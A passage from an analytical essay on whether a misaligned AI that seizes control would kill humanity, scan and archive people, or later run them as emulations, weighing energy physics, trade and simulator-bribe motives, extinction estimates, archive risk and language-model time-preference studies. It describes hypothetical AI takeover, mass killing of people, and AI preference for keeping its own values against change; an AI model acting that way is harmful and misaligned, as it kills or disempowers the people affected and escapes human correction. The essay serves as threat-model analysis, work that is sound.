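They also correct two smaller points. First, cooling a computer does not have to waste negentropy, because an ideal refrigerator can recover what it used when the computer warms up again. An AI that wants fewer errors can therefore cool its hardware now. Second, a reversible computer loses less energy to friction when it runs more slowly. This gives an AI short of energy a reason to run people slowly, but not a reason to delay running them.

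They acknowledge that their own model is crude. It treats the sky as an infinite heat bath, although any region contains only a finite amount of radiation, which thins out as space expands. If that matters, both sides' conclusions might fail. They also doubt whether a real civilization could insulate its matter well enough, or exchange heat with such thin radiation fast enough, for waiting to work even at the very end.

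Sandberg told the critics that they had summarized the argument for waiting fairly, but there seems to be no published reply to their criticism. Later work mostly repeats or supports it. Garrett cites it as an answer to the aestivation hypothesis, and *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* mentions criticism based on both thermodynamics and opportunity cost. Gurses derives a general limit on how fast a civilization can reset random bits. The limit depends on how fast the civilization can dispose of entropy by any means, including by transferring it to a stock of low-entropy matter. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) likewise treats negentropy as the limit on a reversible computer's blank memory.

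Sandberg and colleagues noticed some of these alternatives. They mentioned ordered matter as a possible substitute for energy, but expected that making it would take work unless it existed naturally. They added in a footnote that very large black holes are already much colder than the background. A black hole of a billion solar masses has a temperature of about $6 \times 10^{-17}$ K, which the background will not reach for another 520 billion years. An AI that could drop its waste heat into one would have a sink colder than $10^{-8}$ K without waiting.

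The reply looks correct to me as a matter of thermodynamics.

This means that waiting to run people would not let an AI get more computing from the negentropy they use, at least until the AI has used up everything else.

### How little energy running everyone would take

Even if Sandberg and colleagues are right, the saving from running people in a cold universe would be tiny compared with what the AI owns. The upper engineering estimate for an efficient emulation was $10^{18}$ operations a second. Suppose, for illustration, that each operation erases 100 bits. Emulating eight billion people would then erase $8 \times 10^{29}$ bits a second. The table shows what it would take to run them all at normal speed for the 270 billion years until the background reaches $10^{-8}$ K.

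| How the AI runs everyone | Power | Energy over 270 billion years (joules) | Equivalent output of the sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| On today's chips | $1.8 \times 10^{17}$ watts | $1.5 \times 10^{36}$ | 130 years |
| At the Landauer limit, 300 K | 2.3 gigawatts | $2.0 \times 10^{28}$ | 50 seconds |
| At the Landauer limit, 2.7 K | 21 megawatts | $1.8 \times 10^{26}$ | Half a second |
| At the Landauer limit, $10^{-8}$ K | 0.08 watts | $6.5 \times 10^{17}$ | 2 billionths of a second |

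At the thermodynamic limit and today's background temperature, running all of humanity would take about as much power as running one person on today's chips. Waiting for the universe to cool would save the AI the energy in half a second of sunlight.

The assumption of 100 bits per operation could be far off without changing the conclusion much. Krauss and Starkman quote Dyson's estimate that a living human produces about $10^{23}$ bits of entropy a second, a thousand times the figure used here, though much of that comes from bodily functions unrelated to thinking. Even with Dyson's figure, the saving would be only about eight minutes of sunlight.

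An AI would lose little by spending half a second of sunlight early, even if that energy could do 270 million times as much computing later, because the rest of its saved energy would gain by the same factor. Whatever that factor is, spending a given share of its energy early lowers the total computing it can ever do by at most the same share. Half a second of sunlight is roughly $10^{-36}$ of the approximately $2 \times 10^{62}$ joules needed for the $10^{93}$ erasures that Sandberg and colleagues calculate for a supercluster.

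The long wait would make a big difference only if the AI had set aside a fixed amount of energy for people and wanted them to live as long as possible on it. If Sandberg and colleagues are right, energy that would run everyone for one year at today's background temperature would run them for 270 million years at $10^{-8}$ K. If Bennett, Hanson and Riedel are right, the AI would not get this benefit until it had exhausted all other sources of negentropy. On either view, an AI that only wanted to run people for a limited time could do so hundreds of billions of years earlier with almost no effect on its other plans.

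### Keeping the archive for billions of years

Storing data takes even less energy than running people, because a stored bit needs no power while it sits still. An energy barrier keeps it from flipping. Gurses gives the height of the barrier needed to hold a bit for a time $t$ as about

$$E_b \approx kT \ln(\nu_0 t),$$

where $\nu_0$, about $10^{13}$ per second, is how often the vibration of atoms gives the bit a chance to flip. Holding a bit for 14.6 billion years takes a barrier of $71\,kT$. For 270 billion years it takes about $74\,kT$, and for 1.4 trillion years about $75\,kT$, so the extra time hardly matters.

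But at three to five petabytes per person, the archive would have to preserve between $2 \times 10^{26}$ and $3 \times 10^{26}$ bits. A barrier of about $140\,kT$ would make it unlikely that heat flipped even one of them in 270 billion years. In very cold storage, bits can also flip by quantum tunnelling, in which a particle passes through a barrier without the energy to climb it. Sandberg and colleagues note that this is rarer with larger and heavier bits.

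Correcting errors would take very little energy too. Suppose the AI had to reset every bit in the archive once a year. At the Landauer limit and today's background temperature, that would take 0.008 joules a year, or about 600 kilowatt-hours over 270 billion years. Real repair machinery would use far more, but storing people would still take much less energy than running them. At the same limit, running everyone takes about $10^{17}$ times as much energy as resetting the whole archive every year.

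Preserved brains are less suited to such a long wait. An AI can correct errors in data by comparing several copies, but it has no second copy of a brain it has not scanned. Damage from radiation and slow chemical change would add up, and the AI could not reliably work out the tissue's original state. It would do better to scan the brains once its industry had grown, then store the data.

The AI also needs something to start the emulations eventually. Krauss and Starkman point out that a hibernating civilization needs an alarm clock, that a clock in warm surroundings needs power, and that every clock eventually fails. If nobody is awake to repair it, the civilization never wakes. Backups make failure less likely. Sandberg and colleagues cite a proof that a system which keeps adding copies, even at a slowly falling rate, can have some chance of surviving forever. They also expect a hibernating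 civilization to leave machines running to guard against intruders. An AI that did this for 270 billion years would be using energy throughout the wait, and at the Landauer limit, another 21 megawatts would be enough to run everyone in the archive for that whole time.

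## Arguments about motive: why people would be kept and when they would be run

An AI without rivals gives up almost nothing by running people once the scarcity period is over. Whether it would then run them depends on why it kept them. The argument for deferral assumes that the AI's reason does not depend on when it runs them. This holds for some proposed motives but not others.

| Why the AI keeps people | Is an archive enough? | Who would run them | When |
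|---|---|---|---|
| To sell them to another civilization | Yes | The buyer, if anyone | Probably hundreds of millions of years from now, or later |
| To earn a reward from possible simulators | No | The AI, for a smaller reward than it would get for leaving people alive | The AI has to commit itself almost at once |
| Slight kindness | Only if people would accept it | The AI | When it becomes cheap, after years or decades |
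| To study them | For some questions | The AI, a few at a time | Whenever it has a question |
| As insurance against unknown future uses | Yes | Perhaps nobody | Perhaps never |

### Selling people to another civilization

Of the possible motives for keeping people, selling them best fits a delay in running them. The AI would trade the archive to another civilization that cares about humans or is curious about them. By the estimates of Hanson and colleagues, such a meeting is probably 200 million to 2 billion years away. The AI would never have to run anyone itself, and running people before the meeting would not help the sale.

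A reader of *But why would the AI kill us?* asked why aliens would care about humans if the AI that humans built does not. The reader suggested that there may be many alien civilizations, so a few might care even if the average one doesn't.

The AI would still need a high price to justify storing everyone. In the earlier example, preserving everyone's brain delayed it by eight days. If it meets aliens in 2 billion years and ends up with 30 million galaxies, that delay loses it about 250 million stars. If it sees a one in a thousand chance of ever finding a buyer, the buyer would have to pay about half a galaxy to make the archive worthwhile. For an archive of only a thousand people, 30,000 stars would be enough. An AI that wanted something to sell would therefore do better to store a sample, unless buyers would pay far more for everyone.

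Soares finds such sales plausible but doubts they are likely. In a Twitter reply to Greenblatt's notes, Soares called the outcome specific and narrow, and expected most ways of reaching it to involve a step that most people would call death. The aliens might buy several copies of the same person, alter people's minds before reviving them, or start running them in a zoo billions of years from now.

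Greenblatt is more hopeful, and estimates that about 60% of an AI's likely motive for keeping people would come from trade and 40% from the AI's own values. Trade here includes acausal trade, in which two parties that can't communicate each predict what the other would do and act as if they had made a deal. In a later comment, Greenblatt gave a 75% chance that trade would make it worthwhile for an AI to use more than a ten-billionth of its resources to keep humans alive. This estimate assumes that the AI cares about acausal trade and that nobody offers it a better trade for something else.

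Greenblatt also thought it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something humans consider nearly as bad as death. A reader replied that aliens could want many things, including a fairly nice zoo that also serves some other purpose. If Greenblatt is right about the bidders, they would pay most for people the AI had left alive, and the AI would have less reason to scan anyone.

### Rewards from possible simulators

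In a 2024 forum post, David Matolcsi proposed a way to give a misaligned AI a reason to spare people. Suppose that humanity, or a civilization like it, builds an AI that shares its goals and comes to control many galaxies. It could then simulate many worlds in which a misaligned AI takes over. An AI that had just taken over Earth could not tell whether its world was real or one of these simulations. If it was in a simulation and treated people well, the simulators would reward it with planets in the real universe.

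To earn the reward, the AI must prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI and change its own code so that it will never harm humans and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it makes itself much smarter or starts testing whether it is in a simulation. Matolcsi offers the AI ten planets for leaving people alone, with a deduction for those it kills during the takeover. An AI that kills everyone but saves and runs scans of them gets two planets, if the emulations have experiences like those of the original people. Matolcsi offers nothing for an archive that nobody runs.

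A promise to run the people it had scanned would come too late if the AI made it after growing for a million years, because by then it would know much more about whether anyone was simulating it. It could perhaps make the promise at once and start running them after the scarcity period, since Matolcsi doesn't say how soon the emulations have to run. But this would earn it only a fifth of the reward for leaving people alive.

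Suppose the AI thinks it is in such a simulation with probability $p$. Cooperating earns it $G$ if it is right and loses it $L$ if it is in the real world. An AI that values resources in proportion to their amount should cooperate if

$$pG > (1 - p)L, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{L}{L + G}.$$

If the AI would lose only Earth by sparing people, then ten planets are enough to persuade it whenever $p$ is above one in eleven. But if sparing people also delays it by a month, it loses about 150 billion stars, and ten planets are far too few. Matolcsi acknowledges this and suggests giving such an AI more than it would lose. By Matolcsi's estimate, a year's delay loses at most one part in a hundred million of the resources within reach, even if there are aliens nearby. Enough people alive today might be willing to give up that much of a successful future to protect their families in a failed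 one.

Soares objected that the survivors might have too little to trade. The argument uses the many-worlds view of quantum physics, in which every possible outcome of a chance event happens in some branch of reality. Facts about computer science and society may already have settled whether humanity keeps control of AI, leaving little to chance. If it would take 75 lucky coin flips to turn failure into success, failure would be $2^{75}$, or about $4 \times 10^{22}$, times as common as success across the branches. That is close to the number of stars in the reachable universe, so survivors who gave up everything could buy about one star for each failed branch.

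Matolcsi replied that the payment could come from any human civilization similar enough to ours to think of the same proposal. The relevant chance of success might then be the chance 200 years ago, when less was settled, rather than today's. After a private discussion, Soares conceded a narrower version of the argument, in which simulators could watch for civilizations in their own territory that were about to lose control of an AI, and make their offer to those AIs. Soares added that this more or less means aliens might buy us.

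It is also unclear whether anyone would ever run the simulations. Wei Dai pointed out that nobody today can bind the people who would have to provide the resources for them. Another commenter noted that a misaligned AI could run simulations of its own, to reassure younger versions of itself that they were free to do what they liked. Matolcsi acknowledges that an AI might also not take the idea seriously.

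### Slight kindness

The AI may care about people a little, because it learned from human writing or because its developers partly succeeded in aligning it. When it would run stored people depends on exactly what it cares about.

If a misaligned AI wants people to have good lives, it has to run them at some point, but it doesn't have to do so right away. People in storage don't notice the wait, so a patient AI could store everyone until the end of the scarcity period and would have no reason to wait longer. A comment under *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a forum post on how people might live under superintelligent AI, describes this policy. According to the comment, the AI might give up the least by digitizing everyone and either emulating or physically rebuilding them "when more convenient", because starting the industrial expansion on Earth immediately would let it reach more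 galaxies.

The same discussion includes an option that would take even fewer resources, in which the AI restarts humanity later from genetic data. It would use internet archives to restore the culture and AIs to play the part of the first human society. This would kill everyone now alive, but an AI that cared about humanity and not about particular people would not need to scan anyone.

An AI might also care about what people want, and many people would regard scanning as death. Greenblatt thinks it would be natural for a slightly kind AI to avoid scanning such people unless it had no better option. A reader thought the AI might instead scan them because it had decided it knew what they would want after a month's reflection. That is possible, but the AI would have to override people's stated wishes for their own good, at a time when it would give up very little by respecting them.

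Storing people would be even harder to reconcile with respect for those who already exist. A commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* suggested that AIs trained on human culture may learn to respect the boundaries of other beings. Such an AI would not create humans if there were none, but it would leave existing ones alone, which it could no longer do once it had taken their brains.

Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something like humans, but expects it to prefer an improved version. People who want to preserve nature might, given enough power, redesign it to end the suffering of wild animals or to suit their own taste. Similarly, an AI might replace us with beings it liked better, which Soares counts as killing us. A reader of Greenblatt's notes made the related point that someone who wants a pet may settle for a plush toy. The approving creatures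 in *AI 2027* seem to be such a substitute.

Christiano disagrees about how strange an AI's kindness would be. He argues that someone who tries to help another creature and sees that it hates the help will normally try something else. Humans do this even for animals far weaker than themselves, and Christiano sees no good reason to be confident that AIs would not. Neither side can prove much from a single example of an intelligent species. But if an AI is kind in the ordinary way Christiano describes, it would be less likely to store people who object.

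### Study and insurance

A reply under *But why would the AI kill us?* mentions science as a reason even an indifferent AI might keep people. The AI might want to understand where its values came from, for example, or how evolved minds tend to behave, before it meets any others. Scans alone could answer some questions about how brains store memories, but the AI would have to run a person to see how they would react to a new situation.

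A misaligned AI would presumably run stored people to study them whenever what it could learn was worth the computing power. It would have a reason to run a few people early, because the sooner it learns something, the longer it can use the knowledge. It would not have to keep running them afterwards, and a few thousand well-chosen people might teach it nearly as much as eight billion. Once it understood human minds well enough, it would have no further use for the archive. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* makes the stronger claim that a technologically mature AI would have no practical use for humanity at all.

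Insurance is a longer-lasting motive for keeping people, because the AI can never be sure that it won't need them. A reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argued that an AI in its first years does not know whether aliens exist, what they would want to buy, or whether acausal trade makes sense. Scans keep most of its options open, since it could sell them to almost anyone or use them to rebuild the solar system and its inhabitants. It would lose only the buyers who insisted on the originals.

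An AI with this motive would never need to run anyone, because an archive could be a sensible precaution even if it went unused for a trillion years.

Keeping people alive leaves the AI more options than archiving them. It can still scan living people later, while preserving them now might destroy some molecule that turns out to matter. So a cautious AI should prefer to keep people alive as long as they do not get in its way or threaten it.

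A commenter under *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggested that an AI may also preserve humans to show aliens, simulators or its own future versions that it can be trusted. How it treats people during the takeover would then matter as much as what it does with them afterwards, so a store of brains taken by force would be weak evidence of trustworthiness.

### How much an AI would gain by not caring

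In a 2023 comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that an AI could increase its resources by something like a billionth to a trillionth by killing humans. Most of this gain comes from speed, because keeping Earth habitable enough for people to survive would slow the AI's industrial growth. Christiano expects the delay to be about a month rather than a year. This fits the cosmological calculations, in which a month's delay loses about 15 trillionths of the reachable universe.

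A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People spend much more than that on preserving the environment, and would probably spend more on treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they don't believe in. Christiano concludes that even a very weak preference about humans, for or against, would matter more to the AI's decision than the resources would.

Greenblatt likewise expects that keeping people physically alive would slow the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Preserving Earth's environment as well would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources. Keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth, equivalent to a delay of two days. Preserving everyone delayed the AI by eight days in the example with 100 million robots, so Greenblatt's two-day figure is the right order of magnitude if the AI can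 work a little faster.

Greenblatt then estimates that, given an AI takeover, the chance of human extinction is around 25% and about half of all people would die on average. Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, for instance because the AI was impatient or in a race. Together these give roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is sufficient. Some AIs might care much more than a little, and others might not want to expand quickly, so Greenblatt puts the chance that industrial expansion kills everyone at 15%. The takeover itself adds about 5%, and AIs that actively want people dead add about 4%.

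These numbers are one person's judgement, and each of the other estimates in this debate is too. Christiano gives about a 50% chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths. A comment on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* puts the chance of extinction at 20%. In a later comment, Greenblatt gave only a 35% chance that an AI's own values would lead it to spend even a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping people alive. The similar figures for extinction are weak evidence, because people who discuss a question tend to reach similar answers.

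None of the estimates gives a probability that an AI would store people. Greenblatt's definition of death depends on whether people would accept being scanned. A commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* gave a 20% chance that the AI kills more than 99% of people, excluding cases in which it preserves everyone's brains and revives them later. The same archive could therefore count as mass death in one estimate and as survival in another.

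A reader of Greenblatt's notes raised the more basic objection that an AI that slightly liked having humans around might always find something better to do with the resources. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents spends their whole fruit budget on peaches, not 1% of it on apples. Even if sparing Earth loses the AI only a billionth of what it could reach, that is still at least a whole galaxy. By Ord's count it is about 20 galaxies, and even a trillionth is about ten billion stars.

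The disagreement comes down to the shape of the AI's preferences. Let $R$ be the resources that the AI spends on its main goal and $H$ what it spends on people. Two simple possibilities are

$$U = R + vH \qquad \text{and} \qquad U = (1 - w)\ln R + w \ln H.$$

With the first, the AI spends nothing on people if $v$ is even slightly less than 1. With the second, it spends a share $w$ of its resources on them, however much it owns. If $w$ is a trillionth and the AI owns $10^{22}$ stars, people get ten billion of them.

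Greenblatt replied that someone who cares slightly may be willing to give up a small share of their resources even after learning that they are extremely rich. People often behave this way. Few would kill everyone on an inhabited planet to get one more galaxy, even if they generally wanted as many galaxies as possible. Another commenter thought it absurd to expect this from a superintelligence, because ignoring amounts this way would make it worse at many other things. That seems too strong to me, because an AI can count galaxies accurately and still have a goal for which a billionth of them doesn't matter.

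Soares doubts that AIs would care even this much by default. He thinks that making an AI care about humans a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it the right goals. One of the discussions included an analogy by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. The sunlight Earth needs would be worth as little to such an AI as a few dollars are to a billionaire, yet billionaires do not give a few dollars to everyone who could use them. But billionaires do give money to some causes, and humanity as a whole would stand out to an AI much more than a random stranger does to a billionaire.

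### Letting people live instead

An AI that cares enough to store people might also care enough to let them live. Greenblatt thinks that once the AI has secured its power, keeping people physically alive would take at most about a thousand times as many resources as keeping uploads. A reader doubted this, comparing many generations of living people with scans that nobody runs. Greenblatt replied that the resources people use in the long run hardly matter, because even giving them a whole star after a few decades would take far less than $10^{-20}$ of what the AI will own. The AI's main loss would come from the delay at the start, and moving people into shelters might delay it about as much as collecting and scanning them would.

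Greenblatt suggests that the AI could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters. It would then move people into them, slowing its expansion where necessary so that pollution and heat didn't kill anyone first, and finish expanding afterwards. Leaving Earth intact and growing in space would probably delay the AI by less than a year, and almost certainly by less than three. As the reader pointed out, that delay still puts several galaxies out of reach.

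Suppose that storing everyone delays the AI by eight days and sheltering everyone delays it by a month. With $10^{22}$ stars in range, the AI loses about 40 billion stars by storing people and about 150 billion by sheltering them. Suppose also that it considers an archive half as good as living people. If it values people's lives at less than about 80 billion stars, it does neither. If it values them at more than about 220 billion, it lets them live. It stores them only if the value falls between these limits, which are less than a factor of three apart. Since an AI could plausibly value people's lives at anything from zero to trillions of stars or more, the value would be unlikely to fall in this range.

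The range is much wider for an AI that considers an archive just as good as living people, as an AI that only wanted something to sell might. But for a kind AI, Christiano seems right that one willing to give up only a trillionth of its resources might store people, while one willing to give up a billionth has no need to kill anyone.

One of Greenblatt's readers objected that living people would take up valuable matter. By the reader's rough estimate, an advanced computer could perform at least $10^{35}$ operations a second per kilogram. If a person needs a hundred times their own weight in supplies and surroundings, each second of their life uses matter that could otherwise perform about $10^{39}$ operations, as many as all of today's computers would perform in billions of years. That number is so large because the AI would have so much computing power. Even with those supplies and surroundings,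 eight billion people would need only about one part in 30 quadrillion of the sun's mass.

The danger people pose to the AI is a better reason for it to prefer storage. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares notes that people who have built one superintelligence might build another, and thinks taking them apart would be easier than watching them forever. Stored people can't build anything. If leaving people alive raised the AI's chance of losing everything by one in a billion, the expected loss would be about 65 times the loss from a month's delay. A commenter replied that the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person, which would not need much compute compared with what it takes to keep the person alive. Christiano similarly thinks much less than a trillionth of an advanced civilization's resources would make serious trouble from humans extremely unlikely.

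This suggests a different version of deferral, in which the AI stores people because they are dangerous and revives them once they no longer are. The length of the wait would then depend mainly on how quickly the AI secured its position, and little on computing power. This version would not explain the killings in *AI 2027*, which, as Greenblatt remarked, came so late that they made almost no difference to the AI's chances.

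An AI that let people live could still build a complete archive by preserving each person's brain at death. About 60 million people die each year, so if one robot needs a day per person, around 160,000 robots could keep up. Preserving everyone at once would take 100 million robots 80 days. Nearly everyone alive at the takeover would be in the archive within a century, and most of the work would come after robots were no longer scarce.

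## Experiments and records: whether postponed plans are carried out

An AI that stores people and intends to run them later may never do it. The archive has to contain enough of each person and has to last until the chosen date. Whoever controls it by then must still have a reason to run it, and that reason has to win against waiting a little longer. The chance that the stored people ever run is therefore a product,

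$$P(\text{run}) = P(\text{good}) \times P(\text{lasts}) \times P(\text{reason}) \times P(\text{start}),$$

in which each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. If each were 80%, the product would be about 41%.

### Whether the archive contains enough of a person

The archive might be worthless from the start. For *What are memories made of?* (2025), Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists about brains preserved by aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation. This method chemically fixes the brain's molecules in place, then adds antifreeze and cools the tissue until it turns to glass. Assuming the procedure went perfectly, the median neuroscientist gave a 41% chance that someone could in theory decode at least some long-term memories from the brain. The median chance that an emulation could behave as if it had the original's memories was 40% if it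 was built with only general knowledge of how the species' neurons fire, and 62% if researchers had also recorded from that individual's brain cells before preservation. An AI in control of living people could make those recordings.

The answers about decoding memories clustered around 10% and 75%, so the median does not show how much respondents disagreed. The survey's response rates were also low, at 12.1% among memory specialists and 7.3% among attendees of a neuroscience conference. A flaw in the method would affect everyone, so a 40% chance does not mean that 40% of people would survive.

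Physicians are more doubtful. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026) reports a survey of 334 US physicians. The survey described a patient preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest, whose brain looked intact down to the synapses. The median physician gave a 25.5% chance that the brain still held enough of the patient's memory and personality for revival to be possible, even in the distant future. The estimate does not cover whether anyone would revive the patient. Kendziorra also runs Tomorrow Bio, a company that sells cryopreservation, according to the Cryonics Society's *FutureNews*. That is a reason for some caution about how the surveys framed their questions, although the results do little to promote cryopreservation.

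Both surveys assume that preservation goes well, which depends on how soon after death it begins. *Brain Freeze*, by Song and Dever, describes experiments on cats by Mike Darwin and Jerry Leaf, who worked for the cryonics organisation Alcor. The brains were well preserved when the procedure began immediately after death, but a 30-minute wait caused extensive damage to the synapses.

This is a problem for *AI 2027*, where robots scan people's brains only after the AI has killed them. In the earlier example, treating everyone took 80 days, so most of the dead would have been decaying for weeks by the time a robot reached them. To make a good archive, the AI would have to keep each person alive until a robot was ready.

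### Losing the archive during the wait

Suppose that each year there is a chance $r$ that something destroys the archive. The chance that it lasts for $T$ years is

$$(1 - r)^T \approx e^{-rT}.$$

The table applies this to a yearly risk of one in a thousand. The last column gives the yearly risk at which the archive would have a 50% chance of lasting.

| Wait | Chance of lasting if $r = 0.001$ | Yearly risk that gives even odds |
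|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 98% | 1 in 29 |
| 1,000 years | 37% | 1 in 1,400 |
| 1 million years | $10^{-434}$ | 1 in 1.4 million |
| 200 million years | Effectively zero | 1 in 290 million |
| 270 billion years | Effectively zero | 1 in 390 billion |

A risk that hardly matters while the AI waits for its industry to grow would add up over a longer wait. The archive would have practically no chance of lasting until the AI met aliens, let alone until the universe was cold.

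But the risk might be far lower for an AI than for any human institution, because an AI can copy data. Suppose it keeps ten copies in different places, each with a 1% chance of destruction every year, and replaces any lost copies at the end of the year. The chance of losing all ten in the same year is $10^{-20}$, which adds up to about three in a billion over 270 billion years. This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. A lost war, a software error at every site or a decision to delete the archive would destroy all ten together. If such an event had a one-in-a-billion chance of happening each year, it would be 100 billion times as likely as losing all ten copies to separate accidents in the same year.

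The risk could also fall over time. If $r(t)$ is the risk at time $t$, the chance of lasting until $T$ is

$$\exp\left(-\int_0^T r(t)\,dt\right).$$

If the yearly risk of losing the archive starts at one in a thousand and halves every century, the yearly risks never add up to more than about 0.14, which gives the archive an 87% chance of lasting forever.

Uncertainty about the yearly risk also raises the archive's chance of surviving for a long time. If the risk is equally likely to be one in a thousand or zero, the archive has a 50% chance of lasting a million years. Using the average risk of one in two thousand would give a chance of $e^{-500}$ instead. Over very long times, almost all of the archive's chance of surviving comes from the possibility that the AI makes itself nearly perfectly safe.

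### Whether the AI would keep its reason

Copies of the archive don't help if the AI loses interest in it. But an AI could protect its goals much as it protects its data, by storing several copies, comparing them, and testing each new version of itself against the original.

There is some evidence that current models would prefer to keep their values. *Utility Engineering* (2025) infers what language models value from large numbers of forced choices between outcomes. In one experiment, the outcomes included futures in which the model had come to prefer something it currently liked less. Larger models tended to be more averse to futures in which a strong preference had reversed. According to the paper, this doesn't show that current models actively resist changes to their values. The result fits the common argument that a capable agent will try to keep its goals because it would achieve less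 of what it wants now if they changed.

A slight interest in people could still disappear when an AI builds its successors, as Agent-4 and Agent-5 do in *AI 2027*. If that interest had a 99% chance of surviving each redesign, it would have a 37% chance of surviving a hundred. An AI might go through most of its redesigns in the first few years, while it was improving fastest. Much of the risk would then come before the scarcity period ended, and waiting longer would add little.

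An AI's plans can also change while its goals stay the same. An AI that keeps people only to sell them will lose its reason to keep them if it becomes convinced that there are no buyers. An AI that values people's lives for their own sake is less likely to change its plans in this way.

### How long a patient AI would wait

Let $B$ be the value the AI places on running everyone, and $K$ the value of what it would give up by starting on the first day. Its computing power grows at a rate $g$, so the share it gives up shrinks at the same rate. If its discount rate is $\rho$, then starting at time $t$ is worth

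$$B e^{-\rho t} - K e^{-gt}$$

to it, as judged on the first day. This ignores the fact that in the central engineering case it could not run everyone during the first 22 doublings.

If the AI is patient enough that $\rho$ is less than $g$, and $K$ is large, it does best to wait until what it gives up by running people is only $\rho/g$ of what it gains. With yearly doublings, $g$ is about 0.69. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the AI would start about three years after running people was first worth it. At 1% a year, it would wait about six years after that point, and at a billionth a year, 29. So as long as growth continues, even a tiny preference for sooner over later would end the wait within decades.

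An AI whose discount rate is higher than its growth rate would lose more value by waiting to run people than it would save in resources, so it would run them immediately or never. Since it could not run everyone immediately in the central case, it would probably not create an archive.

A perfectly patient AI, with $\rho = 0$, has the opposite problem, because it always does better to wait for another doubling, which halves what it gives up by running people. This indefinite waiting is a version of the endlessly postponed splurge that Sandberg and colleagues worried about. When growth stops, the AI neither gains nor loses by waiting, so it has no reason to start on any particular day. The argument for deferral relies on the assumption that the AI's reason for keeping people does not depend on the date. This amounts to setting $\rho$ to zero, so the assumption that makes the AI willing to wait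 also removes its reason to stop waiting.

The risk of losing the archive would keep a patient AI from postponing forever. If the archive has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being destroyed each year, a perfectly patient AI that wants to run people should start once doing so means giving up only about a seven-hundredth of what it gains. If computing power doubles every year, that happens about nine years after running them first becomes worthwhile. An AI that cares about the people it stored should therefore run them fairly early unless it is certain it can keep them safe.

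### How hyperbolic discounting can postpone a plan forever

With a constant discount rate, an AI that plans to start in ten years will still want to start when the ten years are over, unless it learns something new. Hyperbolic discounting lacks this consistency. A common form values a result after a delay $t$ at

$$\frac{1}{1 + kt}$$

of its immediate value. Between now and next year, the value drops steeply. Between a hundred years from now and a hundred and one, it hardly changes.

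Suppose $k$ is 1 per year, and the AI has to give up 6 units of value to start running people and gets 10 units a year later. Starting today is worth $-6 + 10/2 = -1$, so it does not start. Starting next year is worth $-6/2 + 10/3 \approx 0.3$, so it plans to do that. When next year comes, the calculation gives the same result, so the AI keeps postponing and never runs people, even though it sincerely intends to.

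The AI's growing computing power would probably break this loop. If the amount it has to give up halves every year, the AI in this example starts after two years. It would postpone forever only if it faced an obstacle that didn't shrink, such as a rival that never goes away. An AI that knew it had this weakness could also build a system that started the emulations on a fixed date, whatever it wanted by then.

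### What language models choose

Economists measure patience by offering people a smaller sum soon or a larger one later, and several groups have run the same test on language models. *Utility Engineering* offered models $1,000 now or between $500 and $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, the researchers estimated the later sum that the model valued as much as $1,000 now. A hyperbolic curve closely fitted the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o, while an exponential curve, which assumes a constant discount rate, fitted them poorly. Hyperbolic curves also fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones, but the main analysis excluded models whose answers did not produce a consistent curve.

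Many models may choose inconsistently between sooner and later rewards. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) gave models a choice between a sooner payment of $11 to $80 and a later one of about $25, $55 or $85. A consistent chooser should wait more often when the extra money is larger and less often when the delay is longer. Most of the models, including several that reason before they answer, did not show this pattern.

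Even a consistent curve might not be the model's own preference. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) includes a conversation in which a model chose between 20 cents in four weeks and smaller sums sooner. When asked how it knew its answer, the model said that it had no use for money and had estimated how impatient a typical human would be. It also mentioned research showing that people discount hyperbolically. A model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong, but this one is plausible. If it is right, the GPT-4o result may be better evidence about the humans in its training data than about AI.

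*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) treats the value of an option as its reward multiplied by a weight that depends on the delay. It leaves open whether the curves that economists use for these weights in humans are right for AI agents, and calls for tests of whether a model's delay weights stay the same in different contexts. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) tries to change the delay weights by adding a pattern, derived from short-term and long-term answers, to the model's internal activity. It then tests the model on 768 questions about taking money now or later. To the extent that such methods work, developers, or an AI working on itself, could adjust how patient a model is.

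None of these experiments can show how a superintelligence would treat an archive. The models neither receive the money nor live through the delay, and a misaligned AI that took over might have been trained very differently. The delays are also far too short to show whether an AI would value a distant revival, because discount curves that match at five years can differ enormously later. If an AI values a result five years away, the longest delay in *Utility Engineering*, at half its immediate value, it would value a result 1,000 years away at 1/201 of its immediate value under hyperbolic discounting, but at only about $6 \times 10^{-61}$ under exponential discounting.

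*Utility Engineering* also found that when models compared different quantities of the same thing, such as human lives, a logarithmic curve often fitted their preferences very well. An AI that valued running people in this way would gain as much by going from a thousand people to a million as from one to a thousand. The first million would give it about 60% of what it could gain by running eight billion people instead of one. It might well run a million and leave the rest in storage, although it would still gain a little from each additional person.

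### People frozen since the 1960s

The closest human equivalent to the archive is cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Perry (1992), in a history updated in 2014, counts 17 documented freezings through 1973, 16 of which ended in failure.

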